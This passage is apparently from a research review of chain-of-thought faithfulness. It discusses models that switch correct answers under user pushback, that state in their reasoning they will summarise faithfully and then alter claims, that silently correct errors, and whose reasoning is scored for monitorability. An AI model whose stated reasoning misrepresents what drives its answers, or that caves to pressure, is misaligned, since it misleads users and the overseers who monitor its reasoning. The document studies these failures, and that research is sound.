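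The interpretation of these results depends on whether Claude wrote "False" before or after its seven steps. The researchers treat the answer as coming afterwards, so that Claude finished its reasoning and then misreported the result. But their standard prompt told models to answer with only True or False, and Claude's wrong responses still ran to about 348 tokens. Claude may have answered first, as instructed, and then explained its answer. In that case the steps could not have influenced the answer, and they wouldn't count as a chain of thought, which comes before the final answer. Claude would have guessed wrong, checked the guess correctly and not changed it.

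The error counts and response lengths don't establish the order. The success of the step-by-step prompt doesn't either, because that prompt both made the model look up each row and put the answer last. A cleaner experiment would keep the standard wording and change only the position of the answer.

Models do contradict themselves when they give the answer first. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), a study of odd habits that models pick up in training, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", replies that this is incorrect and that the correct answer is 5+8=13. Haiku rejected most small sums this way. The rejection comes before the correct sum, so the sum can't have caused it.

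### When the user keeps objecting

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, studied what happens when someone tries to change a model's answer, which nobody did in the logic problems. They asked models a question and then challenged the answer eight times in a row. The challenges included expressions of doubt, emotional appeals, claims about what experts or most people think, and suggestions of a wrong answer, but no new evidence.

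In one conversation, Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model with downloadable weights, answered a multiple-choice question about where tonsil tissue is commonly found. When the user asked, "Are you sure?", the model went through the options again in its chain of thought and settled on C, the correct answer in the dataset, but its reply gave D.

To count such cases, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-32B read each chain of thought, without seeing the question or the correct answer, and report which option the reasoning reached, if any. This test is less demanding than following the steps, because the reader only has to find a stated conclusion. For questions that the model first got right and later got wrong, they then checked what the chain of thought concluded at the first wrong answer. They ran Qwen3-32B both with its separate thinking text switched on and with it off.

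| Questions | Thinking | Answer changed to a wrong one | Chain still right at the first change | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, four options | On | 12.0% | 50.7% | 6.1% |
| General knowledge, four options | Off | 30.1% | 12.8% | 3.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (14 subjects, up to ten options) | On | 17.5% | 50.0% | 8.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 37.1% | 14.6% | 5.4% |
| General knowledge, no options given | On | 25.4% | 55.1% | 14.0% |
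| GSM8K (school mathematics) | On | 4.3% | 32.0% | 1.4% |

With thinking on, the chain of thought was still right in about half of the first changes, except in mathematics. That share fell to 12–15% with thinking off. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the gap between what the model works out and what it answers.

The effect looks smaller in the last column, which gives a rough rate per question. On the four-option questions, thinking raised the rate of wrong answers after right reasoning from about 4% to 6%, while the rate of other changes to a wrong answer fell from about 26% to 6%. Contradictions therefore make up a larger share of the remaining failures mainly because thinking prevented most of the cases in which the reasoning also went wrong, which is a good result for reasoning.

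Results from other models suggest that keeping the thinking text separate from the reply matters. GPT-OSS-20B, which also has separate thinking text, still had the right answer in its chain in 52.9% of first changes on MMLU-Pro. The figure was 19–22% for Gemma-4-31B-it, which the researchers ran with its thinking mode off and asked to reason within the reply. Both results come from small numbers of changes. The difference may arise because a model that writes its argument and answer in the same reply tends to keep them consistent, while a model replying to an unhappy user can ignore separate thinking that the user may never see.

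The counts may be too high because the original reader saw at most 6,000 characters of each chain. Li and colleagues report that the user's wrong suggestion tends to appear late in the chain, so if the cut removed the end of a long chain, a model that switched to the wrong answer there would seem to have kept to the right one. They also had GPT-4o check 260 cases. Among those labelled as right reasoning with a wrong answer, it found the same conclusion as the original reader in 86% of cases, no clear conclusion in 13% and a different one in 1%. That is decent agreement, but a second reader given the same excerpt would make the same mistake.

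The researchers also tried rewriting each reply to match the conclusion of its chain of thought, but this lowered accuracy on both multiple-choice datasets. They attribute the drop to the same late contamination, since a chain written under pressure contains the user's preferred option as well as the correct one.

Just before Qwen3-32B wrote its letter, the correct letter was the most likely next token in 84% of the contradictory cases, with an average probability of 0.82 across those cases. Li and colleagues infer that something after the reasoning overrides it. Some of these cases could also be due to chance. A model that samples its letter from such probabilities will pick a wrong one nearly a fifth of the time, and the researchers looked only at conversations where the letter was wrong.

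*When the Chain of Thought Knows Better* applies a similar scheme to safety, labelling the chain of thought and the output separately as safe or unsafe. It labels every turn because a model can adopt an unsafe position early in a long conversation and keep defending it, while its refusal rate on the final turn looks normal.

### Promising one thing and doing another

A model might also state in its chain of thought how it will carry out a task and then do something else. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for this, among other behaviours, in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, identical except for one central claim that models would accept as true in one version and reject in the other. They asked 22 model versions to summarise the documents. They use "faithfulness" to mean faithfulness to the source document, not the faithfulness of a chain of thought.

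When asked directly, every model reported the claims it disagreed with less faithfully, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Zahraei and colleagues also had the models reason before summarizing, and sorted that reasoning into seven types. In the type they call compliant reasoning, the model writes that it will report the document as written, but then alters the claim in its summary. They consider this type the most alarming for anyone trying to understand a model by reading its reasoning.

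Sound steps seem to end in a different answer only rarely. On safety-related documents making claims it rejected, Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued in 96.7% of its chains that the source was misinformation and then declined to report the claim, so compliant reasoning and all other types combined made up at most 3.3%. DeepSeek-V3 reasoned and summarised faithfully 81.3% of the time, so at most 18.7% of its chains were of the six problematic types. When the researchers gave seven models 328 real posts containing health misinformation, which should have produced nearly 2,300 responses with a chain of thought, compliant reasoning never appeared.

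In Claude's usual failure, the chain of thought gives reasons against reporting the claim, and the output doesn't report it. The model hasn't done what the user asked, but its reasoning and output agree, so the failure would not show up as a divergence. GPT-4o's chains were more often about the structure or style of the summary, and didn't mention that the model would change the claim. A follower would probably have to call many of those chains undetermined.

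### Which of these are unfaithful?

The most innocent explanation is that the model reasons correctly and then misstates its answer, like a student who solves an exam question but ticks the wrong box. The student's working is still an honest record of how they solved it. The Novel Operator Test describes Claude's errors this way, calling the reasoning faithful and attributing the errors to the output. If that is right, the written reasoning leaves out the final slip, but it would be harsh to call it unfaithful.

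All 31 errors turned True into False, though, which is unlikely if they were simple slips. If half the problems have the answer True and slips are equally likely in either direction, the chance of this is 1 in 2³¹, or about one in two billion. A prior towards False, meaning a leaning towards that answer before the model works through the problem, fits much better. The prior would have to be weak or apply only to certain chains, because Claude still got almost nine in ten of the depth-7 problems right in the second run. When a prior decides the answer, the chain of thought is unfaithful as an account of that answer, even if its steps are correct, because it leaves out what decided the answer.

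The same reasoning applies to social pressure. When Qwen3-32B works out C but answers D because the user seems doubtful, its chain of thought doesn't describe what produced D. Someone reading the whole conversation could guess the cause, but someone reading only the chain would expect C. Compliant reasoning is worse if the model's commitment never affected what it wrote, because the chain then gives a false account of how the model will behave. If the model lost track of its commitment, the mismatch is closer to a slip.

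Some contradictions are stated openly in the chain. Rathva (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction*, describes a model that proved its own answer wrong, acknowledged the contradiction and submitted the answer anyway. The chain doesn't explain why the model kept the wrong answer.

Formatting problems come from how researchers collect and score answers, so they are not unfaithfulness. GPT-4o appeared to get only 44% of the ZENT problems right at depth 5 because a limit of 256 tokens cut its responses short. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it got all of them right. A scoring problem may explain a result in *Omanic* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step questions. Asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason first improved its multiple-choice accuracy but lowered its open-ended scores, which depend on how closely the wording matches a reference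 answer. Its responses also became much longer, and extra words can lower these scores even when the answer is right.

Broad counts of mismatches are therefore hard to use. *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* reports mismatches in 38% of 480 evaluations on ConceptARC, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples. That figure combines wrong answers after sound reasoning with right answers after flawed reasoning, and the second group would include silent corrections. The judge also scored whether the model understood the concept, regardless of its output. A model can understand that a shape should be reflected and still put one square in the wrong place. It has then made a mistake in carrying out the rule, but it may still have followed its written steps.

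## How do wrong steps end in a right answer?

Silent corrections are hard to find in ordinary transcripts, so researchers often insert the mistake. Yee and colleagues did this in 2024 with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. They collected each model's solutions to school mathematics problems, kept those with valid reasoning and a correct answer, and changed one number, usually by 1, 2 or 3. They then gave the model the question and its solution up to and including the altered number, and the model continued from there. The researchers checked by hand that each error would lead to a wrong answer if the model carried it forward, so a right answer meant that the model had recovered.

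In some recoveries, which Yee and colleagues call "faithful", the model pointed out the mistake and fixed it. In others, which they call "unfaithful", it reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake. They sorted the responses by hand because they couldn't build an accurate automatic method.

All three models recovered more often when the error was more obvious, with the inserted number too large by 101 instead of 1. GPT-4 made more open recoveries and fewer silent ones, while most of the additional recoveries in Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 were silent. Garbling ten characters in the earlier text, to suggest that it might contain mistakes, had a similar effect, though a weaker one in Llama 3. Telling the models to notice and fix mistakes hardly changed the total number of recoveries, but more of them were open.

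The researchers also varied how much evidence GPT-4 had for the right value. GPT-4 recovered most often when the error was in a number that the text had already stated correctly, so the right value was there to copy. It recovered less often when the error was in a new calculation, where it had nothing to copy, and least often when the wrong result appeared twice and so seemed to be confirmed. Open recoveries followed this pattern closely, while silent ones depended much less on the evidence.

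Yee and colleagues conclude that open and silent recoveries have distinct mechanisms. The results also fit a simpler account, in which a model first detects that something is wrong and then either mentions it or doesn't. A very large error might make GPT-4 more likely to mention the problem and Claude more likely to write the right number without comment.

### A wrong conclusion followed by a right answer

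Phan and colleagues ran a similar experiment on reasoning models in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They compared the conclusion of each chain of thought with the final answer.

GPT-5 was asked to write the opening of a solution and stop right after an arithmetic error. The model under test then finished the chain of thought and answered. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18 a day. The inserted opening contains the error 3 + 4 = 6. DeepSeek-R1-32B continued with 16 − 6 = 10, concluded that Janet makes $20, and then gave $18 as its final answer. A follower who accepts the written results gets $20, so the final answer clearly diverges from the stated steps.

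The researchers tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained on R1's outputs. On altered problems from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the model with 8 billion parameters recovered silently in 55.1% of cases, the one with 14 billion in 77.4%, and the one with 32 billion in 74.0%. They recovered openly in fewer than 6% of cases. On the harder MATH500 problems, the silent recovery rates were 41.0%, 58.2% and 53.8%, in the same order.

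Qwen3-4B, a small model from another family, corrected the error in its chain of thought far more often than the R1 models did, in roughly 40% of the GSM8K cases and 80% of the MATH500 cases. Its silent rate was 20.1% on GSM8K. On MATH500 it was 5.8% in one table, though the paper gives higher figures elsewhere.

Silent correction also occurs in models without special reasoning training. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* reports recoveries from inserted errors in every model tested, including models of this kind, some of which corrected the error without mentioning it.

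### How often it happens without an inserted error

Phan and colleagues also ran their four models on the original problems. The 8-billion-parameter R1 model gave a right final answer after a wrong chain of thought in 1.9% of GSM8K cases. The rate was less than 1% for every other combination of model and dataset.

This drop is partly because there were fewer errors to recover from. Every altered problem starts with an error, but the 8-billion-parameter model's own chain of thought was wrong on only 17.5% of the GSM8K problems, so its rate of silent recovery couldn't have been higher than that. A fairer comparison counts only chains that ended wrongly. The model recovered from about 11% of those when the error was its own and at least 55% when GPT-5 had written it. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were about 7% and at least 77%.

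The remaining gap probably comes from the kind of error. GPT-5's mistakes are slips in simple sums, in problems the model can usually solve. When a model's own chain of thought goes wrong, the model has often misunderstood the problem or doesn't know how to solve it, and rechecking won't necessarily help. The 55–77% therefore measures how well these models recover from another model's slips, not the share of ordinary answers, or even of ordinary errors, that they silently correct.

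Arcuschin and colleagues looked for silent corrections without inserting errors. The March 2025 version of *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports the results as "restoration errors". The researchers collected solutions from five models that don't produce separate thinking text and kept those with correct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then checked which steps mattered to the answer, which were wrong, and whether the model had later fixed them without saying so.

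| Problems | Correct answers with a silent correction |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0–0.12% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.44–2.07% |
| MMLU (mathematics and physics questions) | 0.22–2.14% |

These rates are too low to support the claim by Barez and colleagues, who cite this work, that such errors appear frequently in multi-step mathematics problems. The rates are a lower bound, since the checking model surely missed some errors, but they are close to what Phan and colleagues found on unaltered problems. Together, the two studies suggest a rate of around 2% or less on standard mathematics benchmarks, at least for models of that generation.

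We also learn less from some cases than from others. In one GSM8K problem, Raj has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many left in his basket. GPT-4o calls the number in the basket *y* and writes that y = 2 × y, which is true only if y is zero. Two steps later it writes y = 2 × 70 = 140 and goes on to the right answer. This could be little more than a slip of notation. A follower who accepts the later line would also reach the right answer, so the test would record agreement. In the Janet example, by contrast, the model never writes the right number before its chain of thought ends.

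### Where the right answer comes from

If a model's chain of thought says $20 but it correctly answers $18, it may have memorized the answer during training, solved the problem again from the question, recalculated using correct numbers still in its chain, or detected the error internally. Phan and colleagues ran variants of their experiment to separate these explanations. The table gives the rate of silent recovery on GSM8K.

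| Model | Standard experiment | New problems | Question hidden for the reply | Chain cut off right after the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 48.7% | 12.1% | 80.5% |
| R1, 8 billion | 55.1% | 68.5% | 41.4% | 67.3% |
| R1, 14 billion | 77.4% | 71.2% | 62.0% | 77.6% |
| R1, 32 billion | 74.0% | 71.6% | 66.8% | 80.1% |

The models might have remembered the answers, because GSM8K has been public for years. Arcuschin and colleagues suspected the same of their own cases and found no evidence of silent corrections beyond likely contamination, meaning that the models had probably seen the problems in training. To test for memorisation, Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite each problem with new names, numbers and settings. In one problem, Janet's eggs became Carlos's oranges, and the answer changed from 18 to 16. Silent recovery remained common and rose in the two smaller models,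 so the models can't have been relying on memorised answers to particular problems. They may still have known the type of problem well, since the rewrites kept the original solution structure.

The researchers hid the question while the model wrote its reply, to test whether models ignore the chain of thought and start again from the question. Silent recovery rates fell, but only moderately in the R1 models, which still recovered silently in 33.0–46.2% of cases on MATH500. So the question can't be the only source of the right answer, although the drop suggests that the models use it when it is visible.

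The researchers go further and conclude that the models aren't simply ignoring the chain of thought. But as in the pens problem, the chain repeats numbers from the question, so they remain when the question is hidden. A model could take Janet's 16, 3, 4 and $2 from the chain, ignore every result the chain calculated from them, and answer $18. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to remove those numbers too and leave only statements such as "she uses 6 eggs and sells 10".

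The models seem to solve the problem again in their replies. In each of the four variants that the paper illustrates with the Janet problem, the 32-billion model's reply starts from the beginning, states that 3 + 4 = 7, subtracts to get 9 eggs, and multiplies to get $18. This happens even when the researchers make the reply begin with "Based on my thinking above". The calculation that produces the right answer is therefore written out, but in the reply rather than the chain of thought. The correction is silent in that the model never mentions it. If the reply's working counts as part of the reasoning, though, the last steps do lead to the final answer.

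Solving the problem again would also account for the results when the researchers ended the chain right after the error. Qwen3-4B's rate rose from 20.1% to 80.5%. In the standard experiment it fixed roughly 40% of the mistakes before it finished thinking, but here it had no chance to, so it made the corrections in the reply. Solving the problem again would also explain why models rarely recover from their own errors, since a model that can't solve a problem once will often fail on a second try.

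Another variant added the word "Wait" after the error to prompt the model to reconsider. On GSM8K, the 32-billion-parameter model's silent rate fell from 74.0% to 30.3%, because it now fixed many errors openly. On MATH500, the rate hardly changed. The model could still miss the error after "Wait". In the Janet example, it wrote that something didn't seem right, checked its figures, got $20 again, and then answered $18.

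### The critique vector

A model that recalculates 3 + 4 gets 7 whether or not it has detected the incorrect 6 in the chain. Phan and colleagues think the models also have an internal ability to detect errors. Their evidence comes from activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

For 1,000 GSM8K training questions, they recorded a model's activations while it wrote its reply, once after a correct chain of thought and once after an altered chain from which it silently recovered. They averaged the activations over each reply and took the mean difference:

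v = (1/N) Σ (h_altered(q) − h_original(q)),

where N is the number of questions, q is a question and h the averaged activations for it. They call v the critique vector. When they translated it into the words it most strongly favors, the list for the 32-billion model included "Wait" and "however", and the one for Qwen3-4B included "wrongly" and "Nope".

Adding the vector to a model's activations made it somewhat better at finding mistakes in solutions it had not written. On ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions in which human experts have marked the first error, accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points in all four models. Subtracting the vector lowered it by 1.5 to 4 points. The effect was larger on the altered GSM8K problems, where Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 77% to nearly 90% with the vector added and fell to just over 50% with it subtracted. Using the model's internal representation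 of the word "wrong" instead had no consistent effect on error detection.

The vector influences how well models catch errors. Whether it explains silent recovery is less clear, because a general tendency to double-check could have the same effects, and the accuracy figures include both open and silent recoveries.

The researchers also trained a classifier on the model's activations to recognise silent recovery. It flagged nearly all the recovered cases, but also about two-thirds of the cases where the model never recovered. A classifier that had learned to recognise recovery should flag few of those, so this one seems to be responding at least partly to the corrupted text, though the researchers consider the rate close to the 50% expected by chance. A second classifier, trained to tell recovered from unrecovered cases, did much better. But the activations it uses come from when the model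 is writing its reply and may already be correcting the error, so it can't show what started the correction.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, are more pessimistic about internal error signals. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether its chain of thought would end in a wrong answer. It scored 0.95 for a small Qwen model and 0.85 for a distilled R1 model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the researchers couldn't use the signal to fix the errors, and they call it diagnostic rather than causal. Shifting the activations away from the error direction raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. Asking the model to try again slightly lowered accuracy, and replacing its activations with those from a correct attempt often ruined the output.

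The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because they used different kinds of errors. Yuan and colleagues studied errors that models had made themselves, mostly in models without reasoning training, while Phan and colleagues derived their vector from errors planted in easy problems. A model may be able to act on a sign of an error only when it can already solve the problem.

### What a right answer can conceal

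Shukla and colleagues call a correct answer with incorrect reasoning a "silent reasoning failure", and point out that a benchmark that scores only answers can't detect it. In Phan and colleagues' experiment, the 14-billion-parameter model got at least 77% of the altered GSM8K problems right, but it openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. Anyone grading only its final answers would think it had reasoned well.

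Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, studied the same gap outside mathematics. Ten models answered questions about passages of text. Some questions required combining facts from several documents, and others required applying logic, as in law-school admission tests. Human annotators checked whether the passages supported each step of the models' reasoning. Of the chains of thought with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still ended in the correct answer. The share was 51.6% for the multi-document questions and 47.3% for the logic questions.

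Outside this test set, the share of flawed reasoning that ends in a right answer may not be half. The set's 437 chains come from cases where three model judges had disagreed, so they are unusually hard to assess. The logic questions are also multiple choice, so a model will sometimes pick the right option by luck.

*GRACE* also uses "faithful" to mean supported by the passage, regardless of how the model reached its answer. If a passage doesn't say where a film director was born and the model supplies the right city from memory, the step is unfaithful in this sense, but it is true, and a follower would also reach the right answer. In other cases the model makes a mistake and corrects it later. So probably only some of the 49.5% are silent corrections.

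A bad step can itself produce the right answer. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models sometimes solved problems from the Putnam, a very difficult mathematics competition, using "unfaithful shortcuts", meaning clearly illogical steps that the models never acknowledged. In one solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet applied a technique for summing a geometric series to a series with no finite sum. Someone who follows the stated reasoning and accepts such a step will reach the same answer as the model.

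Barez and colleagues describe reasoning with a silent correction as still partially useful, since the answer is right even if the stated steps are wrong. How useful it is depends on what the reader needs. The $18 is enough for someone who only wants to know Janet's income, but someone planning how many egg boxes she needs would look for the number of eggs she sells, which the chain of thought gives as 10 instead of 9.

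## Do other readers reach the same answer from the same steps?

The model that miscounted Janet's eggs still gave the right income. Another reader of the same chain of thought might repeat the mistake of adding 3 and 4 to get 6 and answer $20, or correct the sum to 7 and answer $18. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave one model's reasoning to other models and measured how often they reached the same answer.

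### Borrowed reasoning

They used five reasoning models: Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, OpenThinker-7B, GPT-OSS-20B, QwQ-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

One model wrote a chain of thought for a problem. OpenAI's o4-mini then deleted every sentence that stated the answer and kept the rest word for word. The researchers gave a second model the problem, put the remaining text in its thinking space as if that model had written it, and asked for an answer.

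The problems came from two datasets. MedCalc-Bench supplies a patient's notes and asks for a clinical value. Instruction Induction supplies five pairs of inputs and outputs and asks for the instruction that connects them, such as "find the smallest even number and return its square root". The researchers used 100 examples from each. They defined agreement between models as

Consistency = Σ_{l ∈ L} I( l_eval(x | z), l(x | z) ), where z = l_gen(x).

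Here x is the problem, z is the chain of thought that model l_gen wrote for it, and L is the set of models. The term l_eval(x | z) is the answer a model gives after reading z, and the function I scores how well two answers match. The reported results are averages over pairs of models.

On the medical calculations, agreement rose from a baseline of 25% to 66%. On the instruction tasks, it rose from 54% to 62% with reasoning chains built by several models. Some models proposed short next sentences, and another picked the one that was least surprising given its own predictions. The researchers scored the instruction tasks with BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are, so those figures aren't percentages of identical answers.

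Giving the steps to a second model is a looser test than following them literally, because that model can correct the text or solve the problem itself. GPT-OSS-20B got 45% of the medical problems right with no chain of thought.

The formula also compares readers' answers with one another, not with the original answer of the model that wrote the steps. Suppose the model that wrote 14, 20 and 15 in the pens problem answers 13, and the other four models read its steps and answer 15. Six of the ten pairs of answers agree, so consistency is 60%, even though all four models disagree with the one that wrote the steps.

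Deleting the stated answers affected Nemotron, the smallest reader, the most. It got 39% of the medical problems right with GPT-OSS-20B's full chains but only 26% after the answers were deleted, so it had probably been copying some of them. OpenThinker scored 40% with the full chains and 44% without the answers, a difference that could easily be noise with 100 problems.

### Why shared wrong answers are more telling

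When two capable models agree on a right answer, each may have solved the problem without relying on the written steps. This is less likely when they agree on a wrong answer, at least if the answer is a number, because they could have given many other wrong numbers. Suppose the correct answer is 13 but a chain of thought leads to 15. If a second model reads that chain of thought and also answers 15, the text probably caused that answer.

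Pal and colleagues found that models reading the same chain converged on the same wrong medical values, even when the text no longer stated them. The five models agreed in 66% of comparisons, but their average accuracy never got much above 40%. Since two models can agree on a right answer only if both are right, at least about a quarter of all comparisons must have been matches on a wrong answer.

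Bad reasoning also lowered the accuracy of good readers. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 45% with no chain of thought to 24% when given Nemotron's. If it had been solving the problems itself, its accuracy would have stayed near 45%.

Models can still make the same mistake for reasons other than the shared steps. Pal and colleagues warn that different models might have a common bias, and four of their five models come from the Qwen family or build on it. A fair comparison would subtract how often the models make identical mistakes without any shared text. Multiple-choice questions make the problem worse because, with four options, two models that each pick one of the three wrong options at random will match a third of the time.

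### What the reader contributes

How much readers rely on the text depends on the task. In *Reasoning that Travels*, weaker models read growing portions of a stronger model's chain of thought and had to answer immediately. On AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only after the text had stated the answer. On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% came before that point, which suggests the readers used their own knowledge.

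When the researchers let the readers continue reasoning on AIME, 88% of first correct answers came before the answer appeared in the text. A second model can therefore reach the correct answer after the answer is deleted by finishing the reasoning itself, so a correct answer doesn't show that the chain was sufficient.

A reader's failure to reach the same answer is ambiguous too, because a terse chain may omit steps that a weaker reader needs. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) had two small models finish problems from partial chains written by 12 reasoning models, using only problems that all 12 had solved. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, but its chains ranked 11th for how much they helped the small models. Overall, accuracy and helpfulness had a weak negative correlation of −0.39. The ranking stayed similar when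 the researchers left out text that contained the answer, so copying the answer doesn't explain the ranking.

Language also matters. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) swapped chains of thought between languages within a single 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They made the model reason in the language of each question by starting its thinking with a sentence in that language. They then gave it a school mathematics problem in one language with the reasoning it had written for the same problem in another.

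Accuracy on Telugu questions rose from under 30% to 87% with Chinese reasoning, about as high as on Chinese questions. Accuracy on Chinese questions fell from about 88% to 40% with Telugu reasoning. The swapped reasoning could still contain its answer, so copying may explain much of both changes.

The language of the question also affected accuracy. With the same Swahili reasoning, the model got 33% of the English questions right but only 26% of the Swahili ones. Translating Swahili or Telugu reasoning into English usually raised accuracy too, so some failures probably came from trouble reading the reasoning, not from its content. Zhao and colleagues measured only how often the answers were right, so these results don't show how often the model reached the same wrong answer from the same reasoning.

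### Readers after reinforcement learning

Pal and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train two small models on the medical problems, and gave those models' chains of thought to the original five models. The table shows results before and after training.

| Author of the chain | Agreement among readers | Readers' accuracy | Author's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.11 → 0.39 | 0.30 → 0.29 | 0.11 → 0.18 |
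| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.25 → 0.46 | 0.25 → 0.44 | 0.12 → 0.45 |

Llama's reasoning improved, so its readers may agree more often, partly because more of them are right. DeepSeek's readers agreed more than three times as often but were no more accurate, and at least 10 of the 39 percentage points must be matches on wrong answers. Training seems to have made DeepSeek's text more likely to lead readers to the same answer, but no more likely to lead them to the correct one.

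Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, used a stricter test and got a less favorable result for reinforcement learning. They trained three small models on GSM8K, either with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers or by having them imitate worked solutions. Other small models then read part of each chain of thought, without the question, and predicted the trained model's answer, whether or not it was correct. For the Llama and Gemma models, the chains were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after imitation. For Qwen there was almost no difference.

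The two findings are compatible. Pal and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, while Sullivan and Koller compared reinforcement learning with another kind of training. Rewarding right answers could make a model's reasoning easier to follow than it was before, but still harder to follow than reasoning modeled on worked solutions. Sullivan and Koller's readers had only 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, so some of the failures may be due to the readers' limited ability rather than the reasoning they were given.

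### Making the answer go through the steps

A system's designers can also restrict what the answering component sees. Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, did this with several separately trained language models, which work from a list of given facts:

1. A selection model reads the question and the facts, and picks some of the facts by number.
2. An inference model reads only the chosen facts, not the question, and writes a statement that should follow from them. The system adds this statement to the list.
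3. A model called the halter decides whether the latest statement is enough to answer the question. If not, the process repeats. If so, the halter receives that statement and the answer options, and picks the closest match.

In one example, the question is how to reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The given facts are that runways are pathways for airplanes and that more pathways usually mean less congestion. The system infers that more runways mean less congestion, and the halter chooses the option to add runways. On true-or-false problems, the halter is also given the claim to be judged, but the claim alone doesn't indicate the answer, because the dataset includes the opposite of every claim.

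This design guarantees that the steps build on given facts and earlier inferences, apart from rare formatting failures, and that the answer can't come from the question alone. The inferences can still be wrong, since a language model writes them. The selection model is also given the question, so it could pick facts that support an answer it was already likely to give.

Creswell and Shanahan tested their system by replacing the facts in science questions with facts from unrelated problems. Without its optional search for better steps, the system still answered 9.4% correctly, while a model trained to write a proof followed by an answer got 30.0%. On true-or-false logic problems, they kept the rules but removed the facts needed for a proof. The proof-writing model's accuracy fell by only about 4 percentage points, to 61.2%, so most of its answers can't have depended on a sound proof. Their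 system's accuracy fell by almost 49 points, to 29.5%, largely because it correctly reported that it couldn't answer.

The guarantee applies only to systems built this way. An ordinary reasoning model writes its final answer with the question in view.

### Scoring legibility and coverage

Another approach is to rate whether a person could reach the answer from the reasoning, without having anyone try. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes two scores from 0 to 4. Legibility measures whether a person who speaks the language of the prompt can follow the reasoning. Coverage measures whether the reasoning contains everything that person would need to reach the model's output without adding any non-trivial steps. A complete derivation in German, in response to an English question, scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

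Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the chains of thought of five models on difficult benchmarks, including AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Scores are percentages of the maximum.

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

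The scores do fall when the text is seriously damaged. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language cut legibility to 50% or less, and removing paragraphs lowered coverage.

But a high coverage score doesn't mean that the steps lead to the final answer. In one example given to the scorer, a model uses the Pythagorean theorem to find a hypotenuse of 5, marks this as wrong, applies a made-up law to get 2.92, and then answers 5. The chain gets full marks on both scores because it contains the reasoning behind 5. Someone who follows the steps, including the retraction, would reach 2.92 instead. The researchers also scored only correct answers, so the results exclude cases where sound steps are followed by a wrong answer.

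These models date from 2025, and benchmark problems may not elicit the least readable reasoning. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage of GPT-5's internal reasoning that is close to gibberish. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now all report evidence about legibility. But they define and measure it differently, so their results are hard to compare.

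### People's ratings and the steps that matter

Pal and colleagues asked 15 computer science and healthcare researchers to rate chains of thought on the medical problems for clarity, ease of following and confidence in having understood them. Chains that produced more agreement among models tended to get higher ratings, but the comparison covered only four ways of generating chains. The participants didn't carry out the steps, largely because many lacked the medical expertise. Their ratings measure what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, and we don't know whether the participants would have reached the same answers.

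People may find a long chain of reasoning hard to follow. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants who looked for errors in models' reasoning said the text was too long and repetitive. Several couldn't trace premises to conclusions when the model branched or corrected itself.

Readers may also misjudge which steps affected the model's answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured a step's importance as its advantage,

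A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where s is the text so far and a is the next step. V is the probability that the model, continuing from s, reaches the final answer it originally gave, and Q is that probability once it has written a. To estimate these probabilities, the researchers had small Qwen models continue from each point 50 times.

In a geometry problem, one step suggested there might be an error in the setup, and a later one suggested an error in the coordinates of point A. The two steps read almost alike, but only the later one changed the probability of the final answer, raising it from about 52% to 94%. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model's responses, only about 2% of steps clearly moved the probability by more than 10 percentage points.

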